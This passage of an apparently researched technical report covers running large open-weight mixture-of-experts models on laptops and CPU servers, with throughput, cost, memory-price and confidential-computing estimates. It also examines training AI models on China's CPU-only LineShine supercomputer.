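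These plans do not necessarily favour the NPU. Microsoft presented them alongside RTX Spark, an Nvidia chip that combines a CPU with a powerful GPU. In June, Microsoft had already begun letting some Copilot+ features run on Nvidia GPUs in PCs without an NPU (Allan, 2026, *Microsoft might be trimming AI excesses, but make no mistake*), though only in an experimental build for developers (Morales, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly testing Copilot+ AI features with discrete GPUs*). Local AI could therefore become common on PCs while the NPU handles only background jobs.

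### The size of model a laptop can run

Published work on laptop NPUs mostly uses models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For example, *FastTPS* (2026) covers five models in that range on AMD's Ryzen AI 300. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves 12 GB for Windows and other programs. A 30-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes 15 GB and needs a machine with more memory. The 64 GB Surface could hold 100 billion parameters, but if the processor had to read all of them for each token, it could generate at most three tokens per second.

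RTX Spark machines start at $2,599 and have up to 128 GB of memory that the CPU and GPU share. Microsoft says they can run DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock On 4-Day Winning Streak*. To fit in 128 GB, the model's weights would have to average less than 3.6 bits each.

None of these laptops can train a large model. Training usually stores two extra numbers for every weight, and for a model with 8 billion parameters these alone would fill all 64 GB of memory in the largest Surface. An NPU that sustained 80 trillion operations per second would need about 190 years to train such a model on 10 trillion tokens, and its rating is for 8-bit integers, which are too coarse for ordinary training. Network speed would limit any attempt to pool thousands of laptops. In the simplest arrangement, each machine would have to send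 16 GB of corrections after every step, which takes more than 20 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

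## Running very large open-weight models on CPU servers

The largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. A single server can hold a terabyte or more of ordinary memory. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran models with hundreds of billions of parameters on such servers, and some of the models generated text faster than most people read. This works because the models are mixtures of experts, which take up a lot of memory but use only a small part of it for each token.

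### Large to store, small to read

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts and picks the few that will process each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, has 256 of these routed experts in each of 58 layers and uses eight per token. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts 654 billion parameters in the routed experts. Each token uses one in 32 of these experts, so it needs only about 20 billion of their parameters, plus the 17 billion in the rest of the model, which includes shared experts that process every token.

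All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026 with 744 billion parameters, takes up about 750 GB in an 8-bit format. That would fill ten of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). CPU memory is much cheaper. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary DDR5 server memory at about $3 per gigabyte and the high-bandwidth memory on GPUs at about $30. At those prices, 750 GB costs about $2,250 in DDR5 and about $22,500 in high-bandwidth memory, which a buyer can get only as part of a GPU.

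Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, suit CPU servers much less well. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2, an older dense model, on two Intel processors without a GPU. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters took less than 200 milliseconds per token, about the time a person needs to read a word, but the 70-billion version took longer. In a 16-bit format, the 70-billion version requires reading 140 GB from memory per token, which takes at least 228 milliseconds at the machine's theoretical bandwidth of 614 GB/s.

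### A trillion parameters on one processor

Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, according to LLM Stats' *Kimi K2 0905*. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, its weights take up 500 GB, and each token reads

*32 billion × 0.5 bytes = 16 GB*

Suppose a processor has twelve channels of DDR5-6400 memory, each of which makes 6.4 billion transfers of 8 bytes per second. The bandwidth and the decode limit for one user are then

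*12 × 6.4 billion × 8 bytes = 614 GB/s*

*614 ÷ 16 = 38 tokens per second*

A dense model of the same size would have to read all 500 GB each time and could not exceed 1.2 tokens per second.

Prefill speed depends on arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. At two operations per active parameter, each token of the prompt takes 64 billion operations, and a 10,000-token prompt takes 640 trillion. At the 20 to 40 TFLOP/s that researchers have measured with Intel's AMX instructions, the user waits 16 to 32 seconds for the answer to start. A prompt that long uses nearly every expert, so the processor also has to read almost all 500 GB of weights. It reads them once for the whole prompt, and this takes less than a second.

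Newer models are more demanding. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. On the same processor, the limits for three open-weight models are:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Decode limit, tokens per second | Wait after a 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
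| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 500 GB | 16 GB | 38 | 16–32 seconds |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 372 GB | 20 GB | 31 | 20–40 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 12 | 52–104 seconds |

GLM-5.2 is smaller than Kimi K2 but slower, because more of its parameters are active. Twelve tokens per second is still faster than most people read, but waiting a minute or more before each answer would be hard to tolerate in conversation. Kimi K3 cannot gain much from further compression because, according to SemiAnalysis, it already uses MXFP4, the 4-bit format with shared scale factors. The scale factors add about 6% to the sizes in the table.

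Faster memory helps more. The 1.6 TB/s memory bandwidth of AMD's EPYC 9996 raises the decode limits to about 102, 82 and 32 tokens per second.

### KTransformers: experts on the CPU, everything else on a GPU

Most published systems add one GPU to the CPU server. KTransformers, built by a group at Tsinghua University with the company Approaching.AI, puts DeepSeek-V3's attention layers and shared experts on the GPU, since every token uses them. The routed experts stay in the CPU's memory, and the CPU does their arithmetic. The alternative is to copy each expert to the GPU when a token needs it, but the connection between the CPU and GPU carries only 32 GB/s, while two Xeon processors together read their own memory at about 440 GB/s.

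Chen and colleagues tested this on a machine with two 36-core Xeons, 2 TB of memory and an Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB. Earlier software ran DeepSeek-V3 on it at 70 tokens per second in prefill and 4.68 in decode. KTransformers improved on this in several steps:

- It rearranges the weights for AMX once, when the model loads, and works through them in blocks that fit the caches. One processor then reached 21.3 TFLOP/s, compared with 5.4 for PyTorch's AMX code and a theoretical peak of 73.7.
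- It switches to AVX-512 vector instructions when an expert receives four tokens or fewer, which made decode up to 1.2 times as fast as with AMX.
- It splits every expert between the two processors, so that each reads mostly from its own memory. Reading from the other processor's memory is much slower (125 GB/s instead of 220), and the split made decode up to 1.63 times as fast.
- It sends the GPU all its work for a token as one package. Another program, Fiddler, started more than 7,000 separate GPU jobs per token, and starting them took up 73% of the GPU's time.

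DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 ran at 5.87 tokens per second. The 20 billion active parameters on the CPU take up 41 GB, so 440 GB/s of bandwidth would allow almost 11 tokens per second. The speed was lower partly because the CPU sat idle 26% of the time while the GPU finished its part of each layer.

To fill these gaps, Chen and colleagues changed the order of the calculation with a technique called Expert Deferral. In the original model, the next layer cannot start until all eight experts have finished. With Expert Deferral, the GPU starts the next layer after the five highest-scoring experts finish, and the other three add their results one layer later. This kept the CPU busy all the time and made decode 33% faster, at about 7.8 tokens per second.

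Expert Deferral slightly changes what the model computes. In the 4-bit version, deferring six of the eight experts lowered the average score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, by 0.5%, while skipping those six lowered it by 13.3%. Wang and colleagues still count such rerouting, along with 4-bit compression, as a loss of quality compared with cloud services that run the original model.

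The split between GPU and CPU would also help with Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. If nearly all the parameters are in the routed experts, each token uses about 50 billion expert parameters, and the other 54 billion active parameters belong to parts of the model that run for every token. At 4 bits, those parts take up 27 GB and would fit on one 48 GB GPU. The CPU would then read 25 GB per token instead of 52, which would double the decode limit to about 25 tokens per second.

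### How much the matrix unit contributes

KTransformers uses AMX for prefill. With long prompts, the AMX version ran up to 10.8 times as fast as one limited to AVX-512. For DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, prefill peaked at about 500 tokens per second. At that rate, an 8,000-token prompt takes around 20 seconds. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 32,000-token prompt takes about 100 seconds because the system slows down on longer prompts.

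They avoided this problem by doing prefill on a consumer GPU, an Nvidia RTX 5090. The model does not fit in the GPU's memory, so their system streams the experts through it, copying some while the GPU computes with others. Copying all the 4-bit experts of DeepSeek-V3 takes about ten seconds at 32 GB/s. That is far too slow to repeat for every token of an answer but acceptable for a long prompt, because thousands of tokens share the same copy. One GPU reached 1,200 tokens per second, enough to read 32,000 tokens in under 30 seconds, and two GPUs reached 1,800.

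For decode, Wang and colleagues used AVX-512 and better coordination between the CPU cores. Their system produced 28 tokens per second from the 4-bit model, compared with about 22 for KTransformers with Expert Deferral. It also produced 21.5 tokens per second from the original FP8 weights. CPUs cannot yet multiply FP8 numbers directly, so other programs expand the weights to BF16 in memory, which doubles the bytes they read. This system expands them inside the core, a step that the FP8 instructions in the planned AI Compute Extensions would make easier.

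In the fastest of these systems, a gaming GPU does the prefill and the CPU's vector instructions do the decode, so neither step needs a matrix unit. A matrix unit matters most when a server has no suitable GPU or its GPU is busy.

*HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for AMX during decode. KTransformers stores the weights in a special order that ordinary GPU programs cannot read. HiNa-MoE leaves the weights unchanged and rearranges the tokens instead, which takes little time because there are far fewer of them. Its AMX code handled even a single token efficiently. On a server with two 32-core Xeons, it read the experts at up to 96% of the measured memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic could have added almost no speed. One expert took about as long to process 16 tokens as to process one.

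In complete runs of three smaller models, with 128-token prompts and answers, decode was on average 1.22 times as fast as with KTransformers. It was twice as fast as with a CPU-only installation of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Keeping the weights in ordinary order also lets the GPU take over some experts during prefill, which raised the reading speed for a 32,000-token prompt from 1,188 to 2,085 tokens per second. That test used a 57-billion-parameter model, so the speeds are not comparable with those for DeepSeek-V3.

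LMSYS has added the KTransformers code to SGLang, its model-serving program. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes running trillion-parameter models on a single machine with limited GPU memory.

### Why a second user slows the first

Batching works poorly for a small number of users on a CPU server because each user's token goes to different experts. Wang and colleagues point out that every added request brings more experts into use, so the processor must read more at each step and everyone's answer slows down.

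We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that each token uses 8 of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts, chosen at random, that a GPU handles the rest of the model instantly, and that the CPU reads 4-bit experts at 614 GB/s.

| Users at once | Experts in use per step | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 GB | 60 | 60 |
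| 4 | 12% | 39 GB | 16 | 63 |
| 16 | 40% | 130 GB | 4.7 | 75 |
| 64 | 87% | 284 GB | 2.2 | 138 |
| 256 | 100% | 327 GB | 1.9 | 481 |

Serving 16 users at once produces barely more total output than serving one, and each user waits more than twelve times as long for a token. Total output climbs only after nearly all the experts are in use, and by then each user gets about two tokens per second. With 256 users, the computation also requires about 20 TFLOP/s, so the processor needs a matrix unit. In practice, some experts are used more often than others, so the overlap between users would be somewhat greater than this estimate assumes.

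Wang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by splitting the waiting requests into two groups. While the GPU computes attention for one group, the CPU runs the experts for the other. This raised total output by 50%.

*CoX-MoE*, by Son and colleagues, is designed for jobs where slow responses don't matter, such as labeling a million documents overnight. Earlier systems split a large batch into pieces that fit in the GPU's memory, so the GPU had to read the same experts again for each piece. CoX-MoE runs each expert on the whole batch at once and divides the experts between the GPU and an AMX-equipped Xeon. It moves part of the attention calculation to the CPU to free GPU memory for experts. It also samples the documents beforehand to find the experts used most often, and keeps those on the GPU.

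On a 36-core Xeon with a 48 GB GPU, CoX-MoE doubled the speed of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, from 16.8 to 34.1 tokens per second. Most of the gain came from running whole batches and sharing the experts with the CPU. These speeds are totals across 512 requests, so generating a 128-token answer to every request would take about half an hour at the higher speed. Across three small and mid-sized models and three GPUs, CoX-MoE was 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast as MoE-Lightning, the best earlier system it was compared with.

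*DualPace*, by Lin and colleagues, gives the CPU a smaller role in a server that answers many users in real time. A GPU often runs out of memory for the key-value caches, which grow with each conversation, before it runs out of computing power. In DualPace the GPU does all the prefill, and when its memory is full it moves conversations to the CPU, which continues the answers from its own memory. The CPU runs on its own schedule instead of waiting for gaps in the GPU's work, and it can send the heavier steps back to the GPU when many conversations are running.

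Lin and colleagues tested dense models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on recorded traffic from Microsoft's cloud. For chat, DualPace handled 11.5% to 90.6% more requests per second than vLLM on the GPU alone, at an average of one second per generated token, including waiting time. The largest gain was on a single gaming GPU, and the smallest was on a server with two data-centre GPUs. On programming requests, which had long prompts and answers of only 22 tokens on average, the data-centre GPUs did better without the CPU. Giving the CPU more than 120 GB of memory did not help, because its speed then became the limit.

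### Cost per million tokens

A CPU server can store a very large model cheaply, but generating text with it is expensive. If the server in the Kimi K2 example costs $20,000, lasts four years and draws one kilowatt, it costs about $0.68 per hour, using Matsuoka's GPU assumptions of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour for electricity and 30% extra for cooling. The measured systems reached between a third and three-quarters of their memory limits, so half the limit, or 19 tokens per second, is a reasonable estimate of its speed. At that rate, the server generates about 69,000 tokens per hour, at a cost of nearly $10 per million.

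Matsuoka cites a range of $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens for an H100, depending on how busy it is. A CPU server in constant use therefore costs about as much per token as an underused GPU, and one in use a tenth of the time costs more than $80 per million. For Kimi K3, the cost for a CPU server in constant use rises to about $32 per million.

Matsuoka compares hardware by the cost of moving a petabyte from memory to the processor. This costs about $0.17 on a new GPU bought in 2026 and about $0.05 on an old H100 that has already paid for itself. It costs about $0.61 on the CPU server above, excluding the staff and maintenance costs that Matsuoka includes for GPUs. GPUs also serve many more users with each petabyte moved. Matsuoka concludes that running a model on one's own hardware is not automatically cheaper, and makes sense when the hardware stays busy or when privacy matters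 more than cost.

CPUs have the advantage in two situations. One is when an organisation already owns a server that it does not fully use, so the only extra cost is electricity, about $1.50 per million tokens in this example. The other is when a small model has few users. Chrapek and colleagues compared rented machines running Llama 2 7B, using Google's cloud prices, and found that an H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU when it handled few requests at a time, because a customer could rent 32 processor cores but had to pay for a whole GPU. The CPU's advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. With four requests at a time, it disappeared when the prompts doubled in length.

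### Memory prices in 2026

Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second, according to Matsuoka. The three large manufacturers had moved most of their production to high-bandwidth memory and server products. New factories will not add much supply until 2027 or 2028, and the head of SK hynix, one of the three, has warned the shortage could last until 2030.

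If the $3 per gigabyte that Wang and colleagues quote predates the price rise, a 90% increase raises the cost of memory for Kimi K2's weights from $1,500 to $2,850, and for Kimi K3's weights, with their scale factors, from about $4,500 to $8,500. Someone buying a single server probably pays more than these contract prices. The increase is small next to the price of a GPU system. Spread over four years of constant use, it adds about $1 per million tokens for a server with 768 GB.

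GPUs have become more expensive too, since memory makes up 40% to 50% of their component costs. CPU servers therefore keep their advantage in capacity despite the shortage, which mainly favours people who bought their memory before 2026, whether in a CPU server or on a GPU.

### Protected processors in a rented server

A company that handles medical or financial records may want to rent a server without letting the cloud operator see its data. Trusted execution environments make this possible by having the processor encrypt the program's memory and block outside access, even by the machine's administrator. Intel offers two versions. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a shared server.

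Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 under both SGX and TDX. On a single processor, the overhead was about 5% to 6% with SGX and 6% to 11% with TDX. On two processors, it rose to 12% to 24% with TDX and up to 230% with SGX, because data passing between the processors must also be encrypted and the protection software places data in the wrong processor's memory. Trillion-parameter models would therefore do best on a single processor with enough memory for all the weights. The study did not test a mixture-of-experts model. Because memory encryption causes much of the overhead, the memory-bound decode stage is likely to slow down most.

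AMX reduced the overhead of TDX by up to 30% for the time per token and up to 2% for total output. Chrapek and colleagues attribute this to less traffic between the processors. But they measured every configuration against an unprotected machine with AMX, so part of the difference may be AMX's ordinary speed advantage. In INT8, running without AMX increased the time per token by up to 1,700%, mostly because the software had no vector version of the INT8 code.

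Nvidia's H100 also has a protected mode, which reduced its speed by 4% to 8%. The mode doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or protect the direct links between GPUs, but Nvidia's next generation fixes both problems. A system that splits a model between a CPU and a GPU would have to encrypt everything that passes between them, so running the model only on the CPU is more attractive for confidential work than for other work.

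### What one server is enough for

One server is enough for a laboratory, company or individual running a large model for a few people. Chen and colleagues report that KTransformers runs on hundreds of machines whose owners need security or want to examine a model's internals, which a cloud service does not show them. A law firm could use one to search confidential files, and a university group could study how a trillion-parameter model works without buying a rack of GPUs. Requests stay on the owner's server, so no outside company can read or refuse them.

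A server like this cannot support a team of AI agents or a public service. If an agent reads 10,000 new tokens at each step, such as files or search results, and writes 500, Kimi K2 on the example processor needs at least 29 to 45 seconds per step. A hundred agents taking turns would need 48 to 75 minutes to finish one step each. Batching could speed up the writing but not the reading, which alone takes 27 to 53 minutes. Moving the reading phase (prefill) to a gaming GPU, as Wang and colleagues did, would cut it to about 14 minutes at 1,200 tokens per second, but the agents would still spend most of their time waiting.

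## LineShine: training models on a supercomputer without GPUs

LineShine is a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, that does all its arithmetic on CPUs. In June 2026 it ranked first on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Chinese researchers had already reported training AI models with billions of parameters on it, the largest test so far of whether CPUs with matrix units can be used for training models as well as running them. At the speed they measured, LineShine could train a mid-sized language model in weeks, but a frontier model would occupy the whole machine for years.

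### Fugaku and its language model

Japan's Fugaku, which led the TOP500 from 2020 to 2022, also has no GPUs. Fujitsu built it from 158,976 of its own A64FX processors, each with 48 Arm cores and 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The A64FX has 512-bit vector instructions but no matrix unit.

In May 2024 a group that included Fujitsu, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The group trained it on 13,824 of Fugaku's processors with about 380 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3 × 10²² operations. The group first had to adapt training software written for GPUs, and made matrix multiplication on the A64FX about six times as fast.

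Neural networks do not always run well on Fugaku's A64FX processor. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a cosmology model that reached only about 2% of the peak speed of 16,384 A64FX chips. Like Fugaku, LineShine combines Arm cores with high-bandwidth memory, but it adds matrix hardware.

### The LX2 processor

Development of LineShine began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) by Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who helped create the Linpack test used to rank the TOP500 supercomputers. The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen unveiled the machine in April 2026 (*Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling*, 2026).

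Each node, or individual computer, in LineShine has two LX2 processors, each with 304 Armv9 cores that run at 1.55 GHz. Every core has its own unit for SME, Arm's matrix extension, whereas in most phones and laptops several cores share one.

The published peak follows from the size of one outer product. An LX2 vector register holds 512 bits, or eight FP64 numbers, so an outer product fills a grid of 8 by 8. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. If each core completes one outer product per clock cycle, the processor's peak is

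*304 cores × 1.55 billion cycles per second × 128 operations = 60.3 TFLOP/s*

Lower-precision formats raise the peak to 120.6 TFLOP/s in FP32, 240 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 960 TOPS in INT8. The BF16 figure works out to about 512 operations per core per cycle, half as many as a Xeon core with AMX, but the LX2 compensates by having more cores.

Nvidia's H100, which US rules keep from Chinese buyers, draws almost the same power:

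| | LX2 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP64 arithmetic | 60.3 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s |
| Peak BF16 arithmetic | 240 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Bandwidth of HBM | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Capacity of HBM | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Power | 690 W | 700 W |

The LX2 is close to the H100 in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use and ahead of it in memory bandwidth. It is slower in the shorter number formats that AI uses, and it has less than half as much fast memory. It also has 256 GB of ordinary DDR5 memory, which a GPU lacks.

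Reaching the full 4 TB/s takes careful programming. The LX2 has two dies (pieces of silicon), and its cores are divided into eight clusters of 38, each next to 4 GB of HBM. Zhang and colleagues measured 450 GB/s when a cluster read its own HBM, 230 GB/s from another cluster's HBM on the same die, 170 GB/s from the other die and 45 GB/s from the node's second processor.

LineShine has 22,680 nodes. *CerebroSim* (2026), a study that simulated a human-scale brain on the machine, also gives this figure. The nodes contain 45,360 processors with a total of 13,789,440 cores, which matches the TOP500 list. The AI runs used 20,480 nodes, with 40,960 processors and 12.45 million cores, though some of the papers on those runs call this the full machine. Press reports of 2.45 million cores left out the first digit, since that total would give each processor only about 60 cores.

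### Linpack and the mixed-precision test

Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a large set of equations with FP64 numbers. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). That is 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). El Capitan, the US machine it displaced, reached 1.809 exaflops. No Chinese system had led the list since 2017.

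LineShine also came first on a second test, HPCG, which resembles scientific programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory. It reached 22 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), compared with El Capitan's 17.4. Each result is less than 1% of that machine's peak, which shows that faster arithmetic does little to speed up such programs.

The test closest to AI work is HPL-MxP. It solves the same kind of equations as Linpack but does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, then corrects the approximate answer in a few steps until it is accurate to 64 bits. In Dongarra (2026), in *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*, a set of lecture slides, the June results look quite different from the Linpack ranking:

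| Machine | Linpack, EFLOP/s | HPL-MxP, EFLOP/s | Gain from short numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 times |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank, Japan) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

The El Capitan row uses an earlier Linpack run on a slightly smaller part of the machine. LineShine gains little from short numbers because its processors do only four times as many BF16 operations as FP64 operations. Nvidia's B200, the GPU in CHIE-4, does 56 times as many BF16 operations as FP64 operations. CHIE-4 has about a sixteenth of LineShine's Linpack speed but more than 40% of its mixed-precision speed.

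LineShine's 45,360 processors have a combined BF16 peak of 10.9 EFLOP/s, so the 7.92 EFLOP/s it reached on this test is about 73% of the maximum. The SME units can therefore stay busy when a program gives them large matrices.

Power efficiency is a bigger weakness. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts (MW) during Linpack, compared with El Capitan's 29.7, and does about 15% less FP64 arithmetic per watt. If both machines draw the same power on the mixed-precision test as on Linpack, LineShine does a third as much arithmetic per watt.

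Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine's Linpack speed and the order of the top ten machines had not changed by November 2026. Only 27 new systems joined the list of 500, the fewest since it began in 1993, because most new hardware goes to AI data centres, whose owners rarely submit results.

### A 6.3-billion-parameter model of the Earth's surface

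Zhang and colleagues used LineShine to train a model that restores compressed satellite images. Satellites now record more data than ground stations can easily receive, store and share. Compressing each image by a factor of 100 to 10,000 discards most of the detail, which the model, trained on years of earlier images of Earth, then fills back in. The version used in the largest run has 6.3 billion parameters.

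On 40,960 processors, training ran at a sustained 1.54 EFLOP/s in BF16. The theoretical peak of that many processors is

*40,960 × 240 TFLOP/s = 9.83 EFLOP/s*

so the run used 15.7% of it. The 2.16 EFLOP/s that Zhang and colleagues call their peak counts only the time spent on the forward and backward passes, and is 22% of the theoretical maximum.

Zhang and colleagues timed 20 training steps and averaged the last ten, so these speeds don't show how the machine would perform over weeks of training. They also compared full-scale training with a four-node run that started from the same partly trained model. The full-scale run reached a given error level in 50 steps, while the four-node run had not reached it after more than 5,000. But each full-scale step processed 5,120 times as much data, so those 50 steps used as much data as 256,000 steps on four nodes. The comparison shows that the full-scale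 run needed fewer steps, but not that it used its computing power efficiently.

GPU systems have often reached a larger share of their peak performance. ByteDance's MegaScale trained a 175-billion-parameter language model at 55% of peak on 12,288 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a chip from 2020. Its speed was 2.17 EFLOP/s, 40% more than LineShine reached with more than three times as many chips. Scientific models tend to run less efficiently, and the climate model ORBIT-2 reached about 16% of peak on 65,536 AMD GPUs. LineShine's 15.7% is ordinary by that standard, and about eight times the share of peak that the cosmology model reached on Fugaku's processor.

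### Where the other 84% went

Most of the speed is lost inside the processors. Real training ran at 1.54 EFLOP/s, 8.3 below the theoretical peak of 9.83. When Zhang and colleagues count only computing time, the speed is already 7.7 EFLOP/s below peak. Exchanging data between nodes and reading it from storage account for the remaining 0.6.

One cause is that each cluster's 4 GB of HBM cannot hold everything that training has to keep, so most of this data sits in DDR5 memory, which is much slower. The calculation for the backward pass of attention, one of the heaviest steps, took 38 milliseconds with its inputs and outputs in DDR5 and 19.5 milliseconds with both in HBM. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserved HBM for data that is needed only briefly, such as most of the results of the backward pass, and moved longer-lived data out.

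The SME units are also idle some of the time, because training involves many short calculations and frequent rearranging of data. The team wrote two versions of the multiplication code for differently shaped matrices, and the program picks the one that reuses more of the data already in the cache.

Their measurements on a single node show how much of the speed came from software. Each row adds one improvement to those above it:

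| Software on one node | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|
| The supplier's standard mathematics library | 51.3 |
| Choosing which data goes in HBM | 26.3 |
| New code for the vector and matrix units | 7.7 |
| Faster exchange of data between clusters | 6.1 |
| Bookkeeping done while the cores compute | 5.0 |

The last row concerns PyTorch, which the team used to write the model. With a GPU, PyTorch's bookkeeping runs on the CPU while the GPU computes. On LineShine the same cores have to do both, and the bookkeeping took 24.2% of the time until Zhang and colleagues moved it to a separate thread, which cut the overhead to 1.9%.

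Speed per node also fell as the team added nodes and gave each one the same amount of work. It dropped to 76% of its starting level on 20,480 nodes, and for a version with 8 billion parameters it dropped to 70% on only 4,096. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters would have to spread each copy of its weights over many more processors and send more data between them, so 15.7% may be optimistic for such a model on today's software. However, a single project on a new machine achieved the tenfold gain on one node, and the HPL-MxP result shows that the hardware can run much closer to its peak.

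### Interatomic models and 32-bit arithmetic

A second group, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), trained models that predict the energy of a collection of atoms and the forces between them. Chemists use such models to simulate batteries, catalysts and drugs about a hundred times as fast as with the quantum calculations the models imitate. In *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, the group used a mixture-of-experts design and tested versions with up to 11.5 billion parameters.

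This training differs from training a language model in two ways. A force is the rate at which energy changes as an atom moves, so training has to calculate second derivatives, which doubles the arithmetic and memory. The predictions must also be precise enough for stable simulations, so training needs FP32 instead of BF16.

The largest version trained on 40,960 LX2 processors at 1.2 EFLOP/s, 24.4% of the FP32 peak. Including start-up, the average over 1,000 steps was 1.03 EFLOP/s. Start-up took about 24 minutes, mostly to set up communication among the nodes, and training took about two and a half hours. Over a longer run, start-up would hardly affect the average.

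Zhou and colleagues ran the same code on another Chinese exascale system, which has 45,056 GPU-type accelerators. It reached 1.05 EFLOP/s, slightly less than LineShine, although it used a larger share of its peak (35.5%). The code requires FP32, which favors LineShine's CPUs. Each accelerator has a peak of 65.5 TFLOP/s in FP32, about half that of an LX2, but 470 TFLOP/s in FP16, nearly twice the LX2's figure. The accelerator system would probably outperform LineShine on a language model in a 16-bit format.

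LineShine again needed more programming than the accelerators. Software changes made training of the largest version 5 times as fast on LineShine and 2.9 times as fast on the accelerators. Part of LineShine's gain came from assigning 32 of each cluster's cores to arithmetic, five to communication and one to the operating system. Another part came from the LX2's built-in copying engine, which fetches the data for the next calculation into HBM while the cores work on the current one.

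Zhou and colleagues trained only the smallest version of their model, with 1.09 billion parameters, to completion. It matched or came close to the best existing models on a range of chemistry tests. They used the larger versions only to measure speed.

### How long a large language model would take

At 1.54 EFLOP/s, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes

*10²⁵ ÷ (1.54 × 10¹⁸ per second) = 6.5 million seconds, or about 75 days*

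and a run of 10²⁶ takes just over two years. Both totals appear in laws on AI training as thresholds for extra duties. The times assume that 20,480 of LineShine's nodes do nothing else and that a language model runs as efficiently as the satellite model did. The 75-day run would use about 76 gigawatt-hours at the power LineShine draws during Linpack. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $6 million.

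The result depends heavily on efficiency. The table compares the measured speed with 55% of peak, the share that MegaScale reached on GPUs, and with LineShine's HPL-MxP speed, which no real training run is likely to match:

| Training run | At 1.54 EFLOP/s | At 55% of peak | At HPL-MxP speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM (3 × 10²²) | 5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens (6 × 10²⁴) | 45 days | 13 days | 9 days |
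| 10²⁵ operations | 75 days | 21 days | 15 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 years | 7 months | 5 months |

DeepSeek-V3 falls between the first two rows. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. LineShine would need about 25 days to do the same training at the measured speed. DeepSeek took about two months with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for China. LineShine would be little more than twice as fast as a GPU cluster with a twentieth as many chips.

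A country with a machine like this can train a strong open-weight model without foreign GPUs if it is willing to take the machine away from its scientists for a month. That would be a real loss to research, since work on LineShine produced fourteen entries for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, according to Dongarra's report. The longest full-machine AI run that either group describes lasted less than three hours and took about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the number in the 75-day run. A run of several weeks would also have to keep going when individual processors and nodes fail.

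### LineShine in H100 equivalents

Analysts often add up AI hardware in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs with the same peak arithmetic. For LineShine's full 45,360 processors the conversion is

*45,360 × 240 TFLOP/s ÷ 989 TFLOP/s = about 11,000 H100s*

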